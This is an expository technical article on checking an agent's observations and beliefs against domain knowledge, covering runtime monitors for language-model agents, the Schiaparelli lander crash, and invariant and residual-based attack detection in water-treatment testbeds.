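# Checking an Agent's Inputs and Picture of the World Against Domain Knowledge

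## What is checked, against what, and when

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses its actions accordingly. Examples include the control computer of a spacecraft, a self-driving car, the automation of a chemical plant, and a program that uses a language model (a neural network that produces text) to look up customer records and issue refunds. An agent can plan well and still do the wrong thing because its picture of the situation is wrong. A sensor may have stuck, a database may have returned the wrong row, or the agent may have drawn the wrong conclusion from correct data.

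One defence is to compare what the agent perceives and believes with what people already know about the field. This *domain knowledge* consists of statements about what can, cannot or must hold, such as that a tank cannot contain a negative amount, or that a shop does not refund an item the customer still has at home. The statements must come from a source other than the observation being tested. A *semantic check* tests whether what an observation or belief implies about the world is consistent with domain knowledge.

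Checking an agent against domain knowledge resembles older practices in programming, database design and engineering. Programmers write assertions, statements that must be true whenever a program reaches a given line. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) applies the practice to machine learning and traces it back to Goldstine in 1947 and Turing in 1949. Database designers write integrity constraints, which every stored row has to satisfy. *Constraints*, a chapter in the manual for the widely used database system PostgreSQL, gives the example of a product price that must be greater than zero. Engineers practise fault diagnosis, inferring a hidden failure from its effects on the readings they can see. With agents, the check often has to test an inferred picture of a situation, which is harder to access than a variable or a row.

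### The loop and where a check can sit

An agent works in a loop. At each step it receives an *observation*, which is information from outside: a sensor reading, a camera image, the result of a database query. It combines this with what it already believed to form a *state estimate*, its internal picture of the situation. It then chooses an action based on that picture, the action changes the world, and the changed world produces the next observation. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for language-model agents, whose state estimates are also called beliefs. The agent never has direct access to the true state of the world at step *t*, so it must form a new belief using only its previous belief and the new observation.

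Many language-model agents never state their belief about the current situation, which makes that belief hard to check. They append each action and observation to a transcript, and the model works out the situation again each time it has to choose an action.

A check can be made on the raw observation, on the state estimate, or just before the action. Errors can enter at each point, so a check at one does not make the others redundant. Wang and colleagues give an example from a simulated household. An agent looks at a table and receives an observation that mentions a knife. It then reasons that it still needs to find a knife and goes off to search. Testing the observation could not have caught this error, because the observation was correct. The researchers collected 100 such cases and probed the agents' beliefs with yes-or-no questions. After acting, the agents strongly expected the wrong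 result, and the observation that contradicted this expectation barely changed it. Adding a true description of the surroundings to the transcript corrected the agents' beliefs and helped them succeed more often, which shows that the fault lay in the state estimate.

*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) illustrates the last position with a refund. The agent retrieves an order and learns that the customer has not yet shipped the item back. It looks up the return policy and then calls the refund tool anyway. A monitor compares the recorded status with the refund's *precondition*, the fact that must be true for the action to be safe. The status does not meet the precondition, so the monitor blocks the call, and the agent goes back to ask about the return. The observation and the recorded status were both correct, and the mistake arose only when the agent tried to issue a refund that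 the status did not allow.

Another reason to check late is that the world can change after the agent observes it. Barke and Murali mention a calendar agent that looks up someone's free hours early in a conversation and books a meeting much later, when those hours may no longer be free. On the other hand, checking the observation itself can keep a bad value out of the state estimate before many later decisions depend on it.

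### Pass, fail and undecided

Write *o* for the observation, *s* for the state estimate and *K* for the domain knowledge. A semantic check is then a function

*c*(*o*, *s*, *K*) → {pass, fail, undecided}.

A check tests a condition, for example that the price is positive or that the return has arrived. It returns pass when the information it relies on shows that the condition holds, fail when that information shows that the condition does not hold, and undecided otherwise. A check may ignore one of its inputs, as when a limit on a sensor value does not use the state estimate.

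The third value exists because of *partial observability*. An agent sees only part of the world, so different situations can look the same to it. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on monitoring systems while they run, defines the three verdicts by what an observer knows. The verdict is true if the property holds in every run of the system compatible with the observations so far, false if it holds in none, and a question mark otherwise.

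Bollig's examples show how long a verdict can stay inconclusive. A machine normally emits the signal *p* at every step and may at some point suffer a hidden internal error. In one version, the signal changes to *r* two steps after the error and stays there, so an observer who sees *r* knows that an error occurred. In another, the observer sees *p* forever whether the machine is healthy or faulty, so no check can tell the two apart. In an intermediate version, *r* always follows an error eventually, but with no limit on the delay, so an alarm is reliable but its absence never proves that the machine is healthy.

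A check that can return only pass or fail must assign one of those results to cases it cannot decide. PostgreSQL's check constraints pass them. A constraint that a price must exceed zero is satisfied when the comparison is true or null, so a row with no price is accepted unless the designer adds a separate rule against missing values. That default is tolerable in a product catalogue but would be a poor one for the oxygen reading in a submarine. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) describes a run on which a standard monitor wrongly returned true for one property and false for another, while a monitor that kept track of what it could not observe returned undecided for both.

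Better domain knowledge leaves fewer cases undecided. In *Predictive Varanus* (2026), a tool for monitoring running systems, the verdict depends on a model of what the system can do next. If every continuation the model allows would break the rule, the tool reports a violation without waiting for the rule to be broken. Suppose the rule is that a tank must not overflow, the tank is nearly full, and the pump needs ten seconds to stop. A monitor whose model includes the pump's stopping time can report a violation before the tank overflows. However, an error in the model can make the verdict wrong.

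A result of "undecided" does not by itself determine what the agent should do. The agent in *OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) looks for hidden faults in simulated factories. A language model proposes explanations and actions, and a rule-based checker compares their conditions with current readings and marks each condition true, false or unknown. A false condition blocks an action, but a missing reading alone does not. An action that depends on an explanation is allowed only if every condition of that explanation is marked true. Inspecting a machine requires no confirmed explanation, which is sensible because inspection is how the agent resolves unknown conditions.

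In the largest factories, this agent repaired 90% of the faults and made an average of 1.6 useless repairs per attempt, while the next best method repaired 65% and made 17.8. But the comparison covers the whole design, including how the agent extracts rules from old maintenance logs, so it is not clear how much of the gain comes from handling unknowns well.

### Five other safeguards, three cases

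Semantic checks are easy to confuse with other protections in the same places. Running them all on the same cases is the simplest way to tell them apart.

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, according to *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025). The first case is a hypothetical agent that queries this account before the bank corrects the balance.

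Tesla cars have braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) made this example a standard test. In the remaining case, from the same experiments, an elephant stands in the next lane. We assume that the car's vision system has never encountered an elephant on a road but still identifies it correctly.

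| Safeguard | Balance of $81 trillion | Stop sign on a billboard | Elephant, correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format check | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Test for unfamiliar input | Raises a flag | Usually passes | Raises a flag |
| Model's confidence | Usually no score exists | High | Possibly low |
| Proof of origin | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Rule about permitted actions | Allows withdrawals up to the balance | Requires the car to stop | Depends on the rules for obstacles |
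| Semantic check | Fails | Fails, given a rule about advertisements | Passes |

A *format check* tests whether data has the right type, fields and syntax. The Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, lets a tool publish a schema for its results. The results must then conform to the schema, and the program that calls the tool should validate them. But an implausible value such as 81,000,000,000,000 can still pass, because it is a valid number. PostgreSQL's manual calls data types "too coarse" for many applications. Format checks are even less useful for images, which, as Kang and colleagues note, have no meaningful schema beyond being images.

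The distinction also affects what an agent should do after an error. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), a second language model reviews each proposed step, and its instructions distinguish syntax errors from domain errors, such as a failed precondition. The agent may repeat an action after fixing its syntax, but the reviewer should reject the repetition if the earlier failure was a domain error.

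Tests for unfamiliar input compare an observation with past examples and flag whatever lies far from them. Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, tested this approach by comparing simulated driving scenes with stored images of normal driving. In its basic form, the method caught 57% of strange objects, such as robots on the road, but only 4% of stop signs pictured on billboards. The low second figure is to be expected, because billboards and stop signs are both familiar and the trouble lies in what the combination means. The researchers conclude that the method responds mainly to visual novelty. They also asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to judge the same scenes. It caught 62% of the strange objects and 12% of the billboard stop signs, so broad knowledge of the world did not make the billboards easy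 either.

The elephant is the opposite case, because the reading is very unfamiliar but correct. A flag is still useful, since the car's planner may have no sensible response to elephants, but the flag is not evidence that the camera is wrong.

A low confidence score is a reasonable warning. Hendrycks (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that image classifiers tend to give higher probabilities to their correct answers than to their errors or to unfamiliar inputs. High scores are less informative. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the airplane shares the features that distinguish cats from dogs. This is because the score reflects only how the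 classifier chooses between its available labels, which don't include "neither". Kang and colleagues found that simple rules, which they call model assertions, exposed errors as high as the 94th percentile of a video detector's confidence. Elhafsi and colleagues observe that even a vision system with perfect knowledge of its own uncertainty could confidently report the stop sign on the billboard, because the image does contain a stop sign.

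A proof-of-origin record shows where data came from and whether anyone has altered it. C2PA (2025), which publishes a standard for attaching such records to photographs and other media, states that a valid record does not show whether the information is true. Authenticating a photograph of a billboard, for example, does not confirm the billboard's claims. Similarly, proof that the Citigroup balance came from Citigroup would not show that the amount was correct.

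Rules about permitted actions are the safeguard most easily mistaken for a semantic check, since both can block the same step. Such rules may forbid an agent to delete a file it does not own or to spend more than its budget, but they usually take the agent's picture of the situation for granted. If a customer's balance is wrongly recorded as $81 trillion, a rule against withdrawing more than the balance permits practically any withdrawal. Citigroup told Lake that its other controls would have stopped money from leaving the bank. The two kinds of check overlap, because a precondition is both a rule about an action and a claim about the world, and the refund monitor checked both. Still, the literature has given permission rules more attention. Barke and Murali list kinds of rules for language-model agents and mark how established each is. Permission rules appear regularly in earlier work, but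 they mark the rule that an agent should drop a belief once it has seen contradicting evidence as their own speculation.

How much a semantic check adds depends on which domain knowledge it uses. Citigroup's $81 trillion entry was more than one and a half times the value of all the companies in the S&P 500, and almost any upper limit would have stopped it. Two employees missed it before a third noticed it 90 minutes after posting. In 2020 the same bank wired $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon when it meant to pay $7.8 million in interest. No general fact about banking rules out a $900 million payment, so catching that error required knowing how much interest was due. If the clerk in the first case had typed $820 instead of $280, no limit on amounts would have helped, and only a second record of the same transaction could have exposed the error.

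Whether the elephant reading passes likewise depends on the knowledge it is checked against. An elephant on a road is consistent with physics and zoology, but a rule that traffic lanes contain only vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians would wrongly reject the reading.

### Consistency and support

A belief can "check out" in two senses. It is *consistent* with domain knowledge if nothing known about the field rules it out, and it has *support* if something the agent has observed gives reason to hold it.

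A belief can be consistent with domain knowledge without being supported by evidence, and vice versa. Suppose the refund agent had assumed that the parcel had arrived without looking up the return. Parcels arrive all the time, so the belief would fit what is known about retail, but the agent would have no evidence for it. With the $81 trillion balance, the agent has excellent evidence, a direct answer from the bank's own system, for something that cannot be true.

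Barke and Murali concentrate on whether what has happened so far supports a tool call, pointing out that a call can satisfy its schema and still be unwarranted. If a customer wants a keyboard with clicky switches, an earlier tool result must have established that the chosen keyboard has them, and a mention of clicky switches by the agent is not enough. Evidence can also become outdated, and its sources vary in quality, so a monitor has to record where each fact came from, when the agent saw it, and whether anything later undermines it.

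An agent risks treating its own expectations as evidence. For example, it may update a record, expect the update to have worked, and from then on treat its success as a fact. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) describes software around a language model that instructs the model to keep predictions separate from the actual state and to delete only values that have been proven stale. The same instructions let the model record side effects that a tool did not report, if established facts about the system and the action taken give sufficient evidence for them. This seems right, because a well-supported inference can justify a record without direct observation.

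The two tests differ most clearly when a question is undecided. An open question passes a consistency test because it contradicts nothing, but it fails a test that requires support. PostgreSQL's price rule is a consistency test, and the separate rule against missing values adds the requirement that a value be present. Lee and colleagues use both tests in one agent, applying the consistency test to ordinary conditions and the support test where an action needs a confirmed explanation. The support test takes time and extra observations, so it makes most sense before an *irreversible action*, one whose effect the agent cannot undo with the means it has. Even a picture that passes both tests can be false.

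### Four outcomes

A check that reaches a verdict has one of four outcomes. A *correct pass* accepts a correct observation or belief, and a *correct fail* rejects a wrong one. A *false alarm* rejects a correct one, and a *missed error* accepts a wrong one. Undecided results need to be counted separately, because a check that always returned undecided would produce no false alarms or missed errors but would be worthless.

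Judging a check requires more than one number, and the result depends heavily on how rare errors are. Ronecker and colleagues report that, over their whole test set, GPT-4o caught 33% of the anomalies and raised alarms on 3% of ordinary frames. Their own best method caught 44% and raised alarms on 17%. It scores slightly higher on F1, a common measure that accounts for both missed anomalies and false alarms, at 0.51 to GPT-4o's 0.47. But anomalies are much more common in the test set than on ordinary roads. If 10 frames in 10,000 contained an anomaly, GPT-4o would catch about three, miss seven, and raise about 300 false alarms. The other method would catch one more and raise about 1,700 false alarms. At two frames per second, the rate at which Elhafsi and colleagues ran their monitor, 10,000 frames is less than an hour and a half of driving.

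Neither figure would be acceptable if each alarm made the car brake. Changing the threshold does not solve this, because in these experiments higher catch rates consistently came with more false alarms. Which error is worse depends on the action. A needless stop does little harm in a car park, but on a motorway it can cause the same accident that the billboard would have caused.

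## Limits on values and on how fast they change

On 19 October 2016, the European Space Agency (ESA) lost a Mars lander called Schiaparelli because the lander's software calculated that it was already below the ground. No onboard check compared the altitude with zero. *ExoMars 2016*, by ESA's inspector general (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), reconstructs the descent almost second by second. It shows how a false sensor value entered the state estimate and led to actions that nobody could undo, and how simple some of the missing checks would have been.

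### From a saturated sensor to a crash

During the descent, an inertial measurement unit measured how fast the lander was turning. The guidance software summed these rates over time to calculate the lander's *attitude*, the direction in which it was pointing. When the parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, the lander began to swing back and forth about 2.5 times a second, and on one axis it turned faster than the sensor could measure. The sensor correctly raised a saturation flag, which indicates that the true rate is beyond the end of the scale.

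While this flag was set, the software wrongly treated the capsule as turning steadily at the highest rate the sensor could report. The software kept adding rotation in one direction, even though the capsule's real swings largely cancelled each other out. By the end, the attitude estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees, so it showed the capsule almost upside down when it was hanging normally from its parachute.

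The error grew so large because the flag stayed set for much longer than the 15 milliseconds the engineers expected. Nobody tested this expectation after the sensor was delivered. At an illustrative rate of 150 degrees a second, an error of 165 degrees takes just over a second to build up, while 15 milliseconds would have added about 2 degrees. Tolker-Nielsen concludes that the landing would probably have succeeded with a 15-millisecond flag.

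For almost a minute the error did no visible harm. Then the radar switched on. A radar measures the distance to the ground along its beam, so the software has to convert that distance into a height:

altitude = range × cos(angle between the beam and the vertical).

If the beam points straight down, the angle is zero, the cosine is 1, and the altitude equals the range. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so for an example range of 4 km, the formula gives an altitude of about −3.9 km.

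One check did fail at this point, when the changes in altitude and velocity according to the radar disagreed with those according to the inertial unit for more than five seconds. The software then used the radar data anyway, because the designers had reasoned that the lander could not land without it. They had planned only for a faulty radar, although a disagreement does not show which side is wrong. The radar was working, but the attitude estimate used to convert its ranges into altitudes was wrong.

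The software now relied on the negative altitude to control the landing. Because this altitude was below the limit for the final phase, the software released the parachute and back shell, then started the thrusters two seconds later. It was supposed to stop them once the lander's energy, calculated from its height and speed, fell below a threshold. On Mars, a height of −3.9 km corresponds to about −14,400 joules per kilogram, while even a capsule falling at 100 metres a second has only 5,000 joules per kilogram of kinetic energy. The sum was far below any sensible threshold, so the thrusters stopped after 3 seconds instead of the planned 30 (ESA, *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, 2017), when the lander was still about 3.7 km up. It fell for roughly 34 seconds and hit the surface at around 540 km/h.

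ESA's software specialists found that the program met its specification, so more testing against that specification would not have saved the lander. The specification did not include the range of possible values for altitude or attitude.

### The five checks in Recommendation 05

The inquiry's Recommendation 05 asks for "robust and reliable sanity checks" on future landers and suggests five of them.

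A check on attitude would have caught the original error. The radar was receiving echoes from the surface, which would have been impossible if it had been pointing at the sky. This check could have flagged the error about half a minute before the software released the parachute. A check that also accounted for how a capsule hangs from a parachute could have flagged it even earlier.

A check on the sign of the altitude would have rejected the value of several kilometres below ground. The check needs no model of the descent and fits in one line of code, but it should allow small negative values near touchdown, which measurement noise alone could produce.

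Another check limits how fast the altitude can change. Tolker-Nielsen gives the example that it cannot go from 3.7 km to a negative value in one second. The wrong attitude produced this kind of jump when the radar data came in.

The recommended limit on vertical acceleration, which cannot exceed gravity during the final descent, would probably have caught the attitude error indirectly. A parachute pulls the capsule upward. If the software wrongly estimates that the capsule is almost upside down, it converts that pull into a downward force and calculates that the capsule is accelerating towards the ground faster than gravity allows.

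The last check compares altitude and acceleration with the timeline planned before the flight. The software released the parachute at 14:46:49, 76 seconds before the planned landing at 14:48:05. An altitude below ground that early is clearly inconsistent with the timeline, even with a generous allowance for wind and thin air.

Any of the five checks could have exposed an attitude error of 165 degrees, but some would miss smaller errors. With an error of 60 degrees, the same 4 km range gives an altitude of 2 km, which passes the sign check because it is positive. The limit on sudden changes still catches the 2 km error. With an error of 10 degrees, the altitude is off by only about 60 metres, and all five checks might pass. This altitude error shrinks as the lander descends, to only 1.5 metres at a range of 100 metres.

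The checks are useful only if the parachute release depends on them. The software overrode the radar comparison after five seconds, and five more alarms would not have helped if it had overridden them in the same way.

### Types of constraint

The checks that Schiaparelli lacked are among a few types of constraint that recur in industrial plants, vehicles and medicine. The table lists the main types, with an example of a wrong value or situation that each would accept.

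| Constraint | What it states | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | A quantity lies between two limits | The level in a 1.1 m tank is between 0 and 1.1 m | A reading of 0.9 m when the level is 0.6 m |
| Sign | A quantity is never negative | Altitude above the ground | Any wrong altitude that is positive |
| Unit | A number is in the unit the program expects | Filter pressure in bar | A wrong pressure in the right unit |
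| Mutual exclusion | Two states cannot hold together | A closed valve and water flowing through it | A valve signal and a flow reading that are wrong in matching ways |
| Conservation | Whatever enters must leave or stay | The change in a tank's volume equals inflow minus outflow | Errors that cancel out in the balance |
| Rate of change | A quantity can change only so fast | Altitude does not drop by 4 km in a second | A slow drift |
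| Persistence | A state lasts at least, or at most, a certain time | An abnormal heart rhythm lasts 30 seconds | A wrong diagnosis that lasts a minute |

Range and sign checks need only the current value. The other checks need a second quantity, past values, or information about where the number came from, but they catch errors in values that look normal on their own.

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (Adepu and Mathur, 2018) gives an example that shows the difference. It takes place at Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working treatment plant in Singapore that researchers use to study attacks on infrastructure. An attacker freezes a tank's level sensor reading at 790 mm. The controller keeps the inlet valve closed because the tank seems to have enough water, and it starts the outgoing pump when the next tank runs low. The first tank then drains until the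 pump runs dry, which can destroy the pump.

A constant reading of 790 mm is within range, positive and in the right unit, and it satisfies any upper limit on the rate of change. A conservation check exposes it, because the level has to fall when a pump removes water and nothing flows in. A persistence rule might also expose it, because readings from a real level sensor jitter, so a value that stays exactly the same for minutes is suspicious.

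*Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (Ahmed and Zhou, 2020) describes a method that recognises individual sensors in water facilities by this jitter, with 90% to 97% accuracy. If the pattern changes, somebody may be sending false readings in the sensor's place. The method needs a block of readings before it can decide, so it can be slower than a limit check to catch a sudden jump.

Unit errors fall between format checks and semantic checks. If a message labels its number "psi" and the program expects bar, comparing the labels is a format check. If the message contains only the number, the program must check whether the value is plausible in the expected unit. At SWaT, the controller starts a cleaning cycle when the pressure drop across a filter exceeds 0.4 bar. A healthy filter with a drop of 0.2 bar would read 2.9 in pounds per square inch, and a controller that interpreted this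 as bar would start cleaning. An upper limit of, say, 1 bar would reject the value. But limits catch unit errors only when the two units differ greatly in size. Few range checks are tight enough to catch the difference of about 9% between yards and metres.

### Predicting the next reading

A conservation law can do more than rule out impossible combinations. It can predict what a sensor ought to show. For a tank with vertical walls, the rule is that the level changes by the net inflow divided by the area of the base:

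predicted level = previous level + (inflow − outflow) × time / area.

For example, a tank might have a base of 1.5 square metres, an inflow of 0.6 cubic metres a minute and an outflow of 0.3. It gains 0.3 cubic metres a minute, so the level should rise by 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2 metres in a minute. If the sensor reports a rise of 0.5 metres instead, the difference between the measured and predicted rises, 0.3 metres, is the *residual*. It corresponds to 0.45 cubic metres of water that the inflow and outflow do not account for.

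The simplest test raises an alarm whenever the size of the residual exceeds a threshold. Writing *y* for the measurement, *ŷ* for the prediction and *r* for the residual, the rule is

*r* = *y* − *ŷ*, with an alarm if |*r*| > *τ*.

The residual does not show what went wrong. The level sensor may be reading too high, a flow meter may be inaccurate, or somebody may be filling the tank with a hose.

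The threshold has to be larger than the residuals that occur when nothing is wrong. Many level sensors, for instance, time the echo of a sound pulse from the water's surface. Ahmed and Zhou note that sound travels about 0.6 metres a second faster for each degree Celsius the air warms. If the air warms by 10 degrees and the sensor does not correct for it, its measurement of a 1-metre distance will be off by nearly 2 centimetres. Sloshing water adds more noise.

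Each prediction can start from the last reading or from the previous prediction. If it starts from the last reading and the sensor jumps by 0.3 metres and stays there, the residual is 0.3 metres for one step and then returns to zero, because every later prediction starts from the wrong level. The alarm then stops while the sensor is still wrong. If each prediction starts from the previous one, the residual stays at 0.3 metres for as long as the sensor is wrong, but small errors in the flow meters add up. For example, if the inflow meter reads too high by 0.01 cubic metres a minute, the predicted level of the example tank is 0.4 metres off after an hour. A common compromise is to start from a level between the previous prediction and the last reading.

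#### Adding up small deviations

A test of single readings forgets each residual as soon as the next one arrives. The *cumulative-sum test* keeps a running total instead. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, define it as

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + |*r*| − *δ*),

starting from zero, with an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *τ*. After an alarm, the total goes back to zero. The *allowance* *δ* is the amount of deviation that the test forgives at each step. It has to be larger than the average size of the residual in normal operation, or noise alone would push the total up until it triggered an alarm. The maximum with zero prevents a long quiet period from building up credit that could hide a later fault.

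If the level in the tank now appears to rise by 0.03 metres a minute more than the flows can explain, the test of single readings, with a threshold of 0.1 metres, never raises an alarm. With an allowance of 0.01 metres, the cumulative sum grows by 0.02 metres each minute and passes 0.1 metres in the sixth minute, when the reading is 0.18 metres too high. A drift smaller than the allowance never raises an alarm in either test.

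Urbina and colleagues compared the two tests in a room-sized water-treatment plant. In one stage, a pump adds acid to keep the water's pH close to 7. The researchers first faked the pH sensor's readings, and both tests detected the attack. Then they made the pump keep running after commands to switch off, while it reported that it had switched off. Only the cumulative test raised an alarm, although both tests had thresholds set for a 1% probability of a false alarm.

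The acid stage also shows that a prediction has to get the timing right. In the researchers' model, the pH starts to fall 35 time steps after the pump starts and to rise again 20 steps after the pump stops. A rule that didn't allow for these delays would raise a false alarm every time the pump switched on or off.

Even a low percentage of false alarms can mean many alarms a day, so Urbina and colleagues propose measuring the average time between false alarms, which an operator can judge directly. In their tank experiment, the cumulative test with an allowance of 0.002 could stop an attacker who knew the test from spilling water while averaging about 170 minutes between false alarms, or eight or nine a day for this one tank. A test of single readings could prevent overflow only with thresholds so low that it raised many false alarms. The 170-minute figure is a rough estimate because it comes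 from eight hours of normal operation and so rests on about three false alarms.

Residuals are useful wherever a model can predict what comes next. In *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017) used a small wheeled robot's equations of motion to predict from its wheel commands where it should be a moment later. If the sensor readings don't match the prediction, either a sensor is wrong or the wheels did not move as commanded. Over 20 experiments, the average rates of false alarms and missed errors were both below 1%, and detection took less than 0.4 seconds on average. These results depend on at least one of the robot's three sensors giving correct readings.

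### Invariants across a whole plant

One tank gives one equation, but a plant with dozens of sensors, valves and pumps gives many relations that hold whenever it works as designed. Engineers call such a relation an *invariant*. A fault or an attacker can get past a single check by falsifying one reading, but can get past a set of overlapping invariants only if every reading connected to the false one is also wrong in a matching way.

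Adepu and Mathur derived invariants for SWaT from the plant's design. Some apply only in a particular state. For example, when the inlet valve is open, the flow meter next to it must show water moving. Others always apply, including one for each tank based on its water balance. To check a tank's invariant, the researchers average the difference between the predicted and measured levels over a series of readings and compare the average with a threshold they found by experiment. In every cycle, the plant's controllers read their sensors, compute their commands and test the invariants.

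Putting this into practice is harder than the equations suggest. In an earlier experiment, described in *Using Process Invariants to Detect Cyber Attacks on a Water Treatment System*, Adepu and Mathur (2016) coded one invariant into one controller and tried three types of stealthy attack in different states of the plant. They concluded that even this simple arrangement pointed to difficulties for a working plant. For the later study, they extended the checks to all six stages and let outside teams attack the plant at two public events. The attackers received technical details of the plant a month in advance, along with published descriptions of the defences. This is a better test than one in which the inventors of a defence also choose the attacks. The researchers added several invariants after the first event, so the original set evidently had gaps.

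Such gaps are likely when engineers write down rules as they think of them. In *Deriving invariant checkers for critical infrastructure using axiomatic design principles*, Yoong, Palleti and colleagues (2021) propose a more systematic method. They start from what the plant has to do, break each function down into smaller ones, and record which sensors and actuators each depends on. For example, the level of SWaT's first tank depends on the inlet valve, two pumps that take water out, another pump that returns recycled water, and the level in the tank that the recycled water comes from. They then build a checker for each group of connected components using decision trees, a simple kind of machine learning that produces readable rules.

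The resulting checkers detected 13 different attacks on SWaT and on WADI, a related water distribution testbed, including some that affected several stages at once, and raised no false alarms. Thirteen attacks are too few to establish a detection rate, but the study supports deriving checkers from a plant's design. The design describes relations that matter only in rare situations and may hardly appear in the plant's operating records.

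### Rules for the output of neural networks

The model assertions of Kang and colleagues apply similar constraints to the output of neural networks, even though no conservation law predicts what a camera will see next.

Several of these limits are persistence rules. If a network that finds vehicles in street video detects a car in one frame, misses it in the next and detects it again in the one after, it has almost certainly overlooked the car, because cars do not vanish for a fraction of a second. Another rule raises an alarm if a network that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs) switches from one diagnosis to another and back within 30 seconds. It is based on European guidelines, which require at least 30 seconds of signal before a doctor diagnoses atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The alarm shows that something is wrong with the sequence, but not which diagnosis is right.

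Under a mutual exclusion rule, three vehicles cannot occupy nearly the same space. For self-driving cars, the researchers also checked whether objects detected by lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, matched those in the camera image. The flicker rule did not help with that driving data, which contained only two images a second. A car can really enter and leave the picture in that time, so persistence rules need observations that come faster than the world changes.

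The longest assertion took 60 lines of code, including shared helper functions. Kang and colleagues inspected 50 randomly chosen alarms for each assertion by hand. Depending on the assertion, 88% to 100% of the alarms pointed to a real error in the network's output. The assertion about objects that appear only briefly did worst, with 6 false alarms out of 50. Even 50 correct alarms out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 94%, so the differences between the best assertions mean little.

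The rules can also suggest corrections. If a car is missing from one frame, its position can be inferred from the frames on either side. Retraining the video network on such corrections, without any new human labels, raised its score from 34.4 to 49.9 on a standard 100-point scale of detection accuracy. For the ECG network, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 72.1%. The video network's larger gain suggests that the flicker rule caught a common and damaging type of error.

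The *precision* of a check is the share of its alarms that are right. It doesn't measure how many errors the check misses. If a network makes 1,000 mistakes and an assertion flags 50 of them and nothing else, the assertion has 100% precision but misses 950 mistakes. A check for flickering misses a car that the network never detects, and the 30-second rule misses a wrong heart diagnosis that lasts a minute.

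### How much the rules miss

Measuring how many errors a set of rules misses requires a complete list of the errors. Researchers who deliberately attack a plant have such a list, because they know when each attack began and ended.

The results vary widely. Cho and colleagues used the whole record of attacks on SWaT to test invariants that programs had extracted from operating data. According to *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), these invariants flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 physical attacks. The others targeted stages without the necessary meters or shifted readings by no more than the normal noise. By contrast, *InvarLLM* (2024), which uses a language model to extract physical invariants, reports 29 correct detections on SWaT and 13 on WADI, with no false alarms. These figures give a precision of 100%, but precision does not account for missed attacks.

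More recent work examines what a language model should contribute once the rules exist. *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026) first applies simple rules that check the range of each signal, how steeply it rises or falls, how much it varies and how often valves and pumps switch. It uses the language model's judgment only when the rules abstain, which corresponds to the verdict "undecided". This arrangement detected all the attacks in a test on SWaT data, both with a small model running locally and with one from OpenAI. *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) gives the language model even less influence. It uses only invariants to decide whether to raise an alarm, and the model explains the alarm afterwards, so a mistake in the explanation cannot suppress a correct warning. The method needs no training, but it carried over only partly from one industrial process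 to another.

In the most informative recent study, *PIA* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026), a language-model agent writes the residuals itself. The agent receives a description of a water network and a year of normal operating data, but never sees an attack. It proposes relations, such as one between the flow through a pump and the rise in pressure across it, and sees how well each fits the data and how often it would raise a false alarm. After about three minutes, it submits a final set of about twenty fixed formulas, which then serve as the detector and run without the model.

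The agent supplies the form of each formula, and an ordinary statistical fit estimates any unknown constants, such as the area of a tank or the friction in a pipe. The detector then scales each residual so that 1 marks the edge of normal behaviour, and raises an alarm when the largest exceeds a threshold. Because each residual belongs to particular pumps, tanks or valves, the alarm also helps narrow down where to look.

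Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues tested the detector on seven attacks, most of which hid their effects by replaying old readings or shifting current ones. With Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, the detector raised an alarm during 87% of the hours under attack, compared with 35% for the best of six statistical and neural-network methods. Precision was nearly the same, at about 89% and 90%, so the detector's advantage came entirely from missing fewer hours of attack. The other methods often detected the start of an attack but stopped raising alarms when the attacker's false readings looked normal. In one case, the attacker replayed old pressure readings from a pumping station. Each reading was plausible, but they no longer agreed with the live readings from a neighboring station that draws from the same pipe.

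The researchers also had the agent write its formulas from the description alone, without testing them on data. The F1 score fell from 0.88 to about 0.60. That is still above the best rival method's 0.50, so textbook knowledge was useful by itself. But many relations that are true of water networks in general need adjusting to a particular network.

The detector largely missed one of the seven attacks, raising an alarm for only 19% of the attack's duration. The other methods reached at most 23%. The attacker changed a tank's level reading on its way to a controller, while the level reported to the monitoring system stayed within its normal band. Every formula compared reported values with one another, so none checked the false value that the controller received.

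## Comparing sources and finding which one is wrong

When sources disagree, as Schiaparelli's radar and inertial unit did, the disagreement does not show which one is wrong. Engineers therefore distinguish *fault detection*, establishing that something is wrong, from *fault identification*, finding the faulty source or component. A car's software can brake once it detects a fault, but to keep driving, it also has to identify which sensors to ignore so it can use the rest.

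### What to compare

The most common cross-check compares two sensors that observe the same place, as Kang and colleagues did with a lidar and a camera. If the lidar covers an area that the camera does not, or if one reading is half a second older than the other, the two can disagree even though both are correct.

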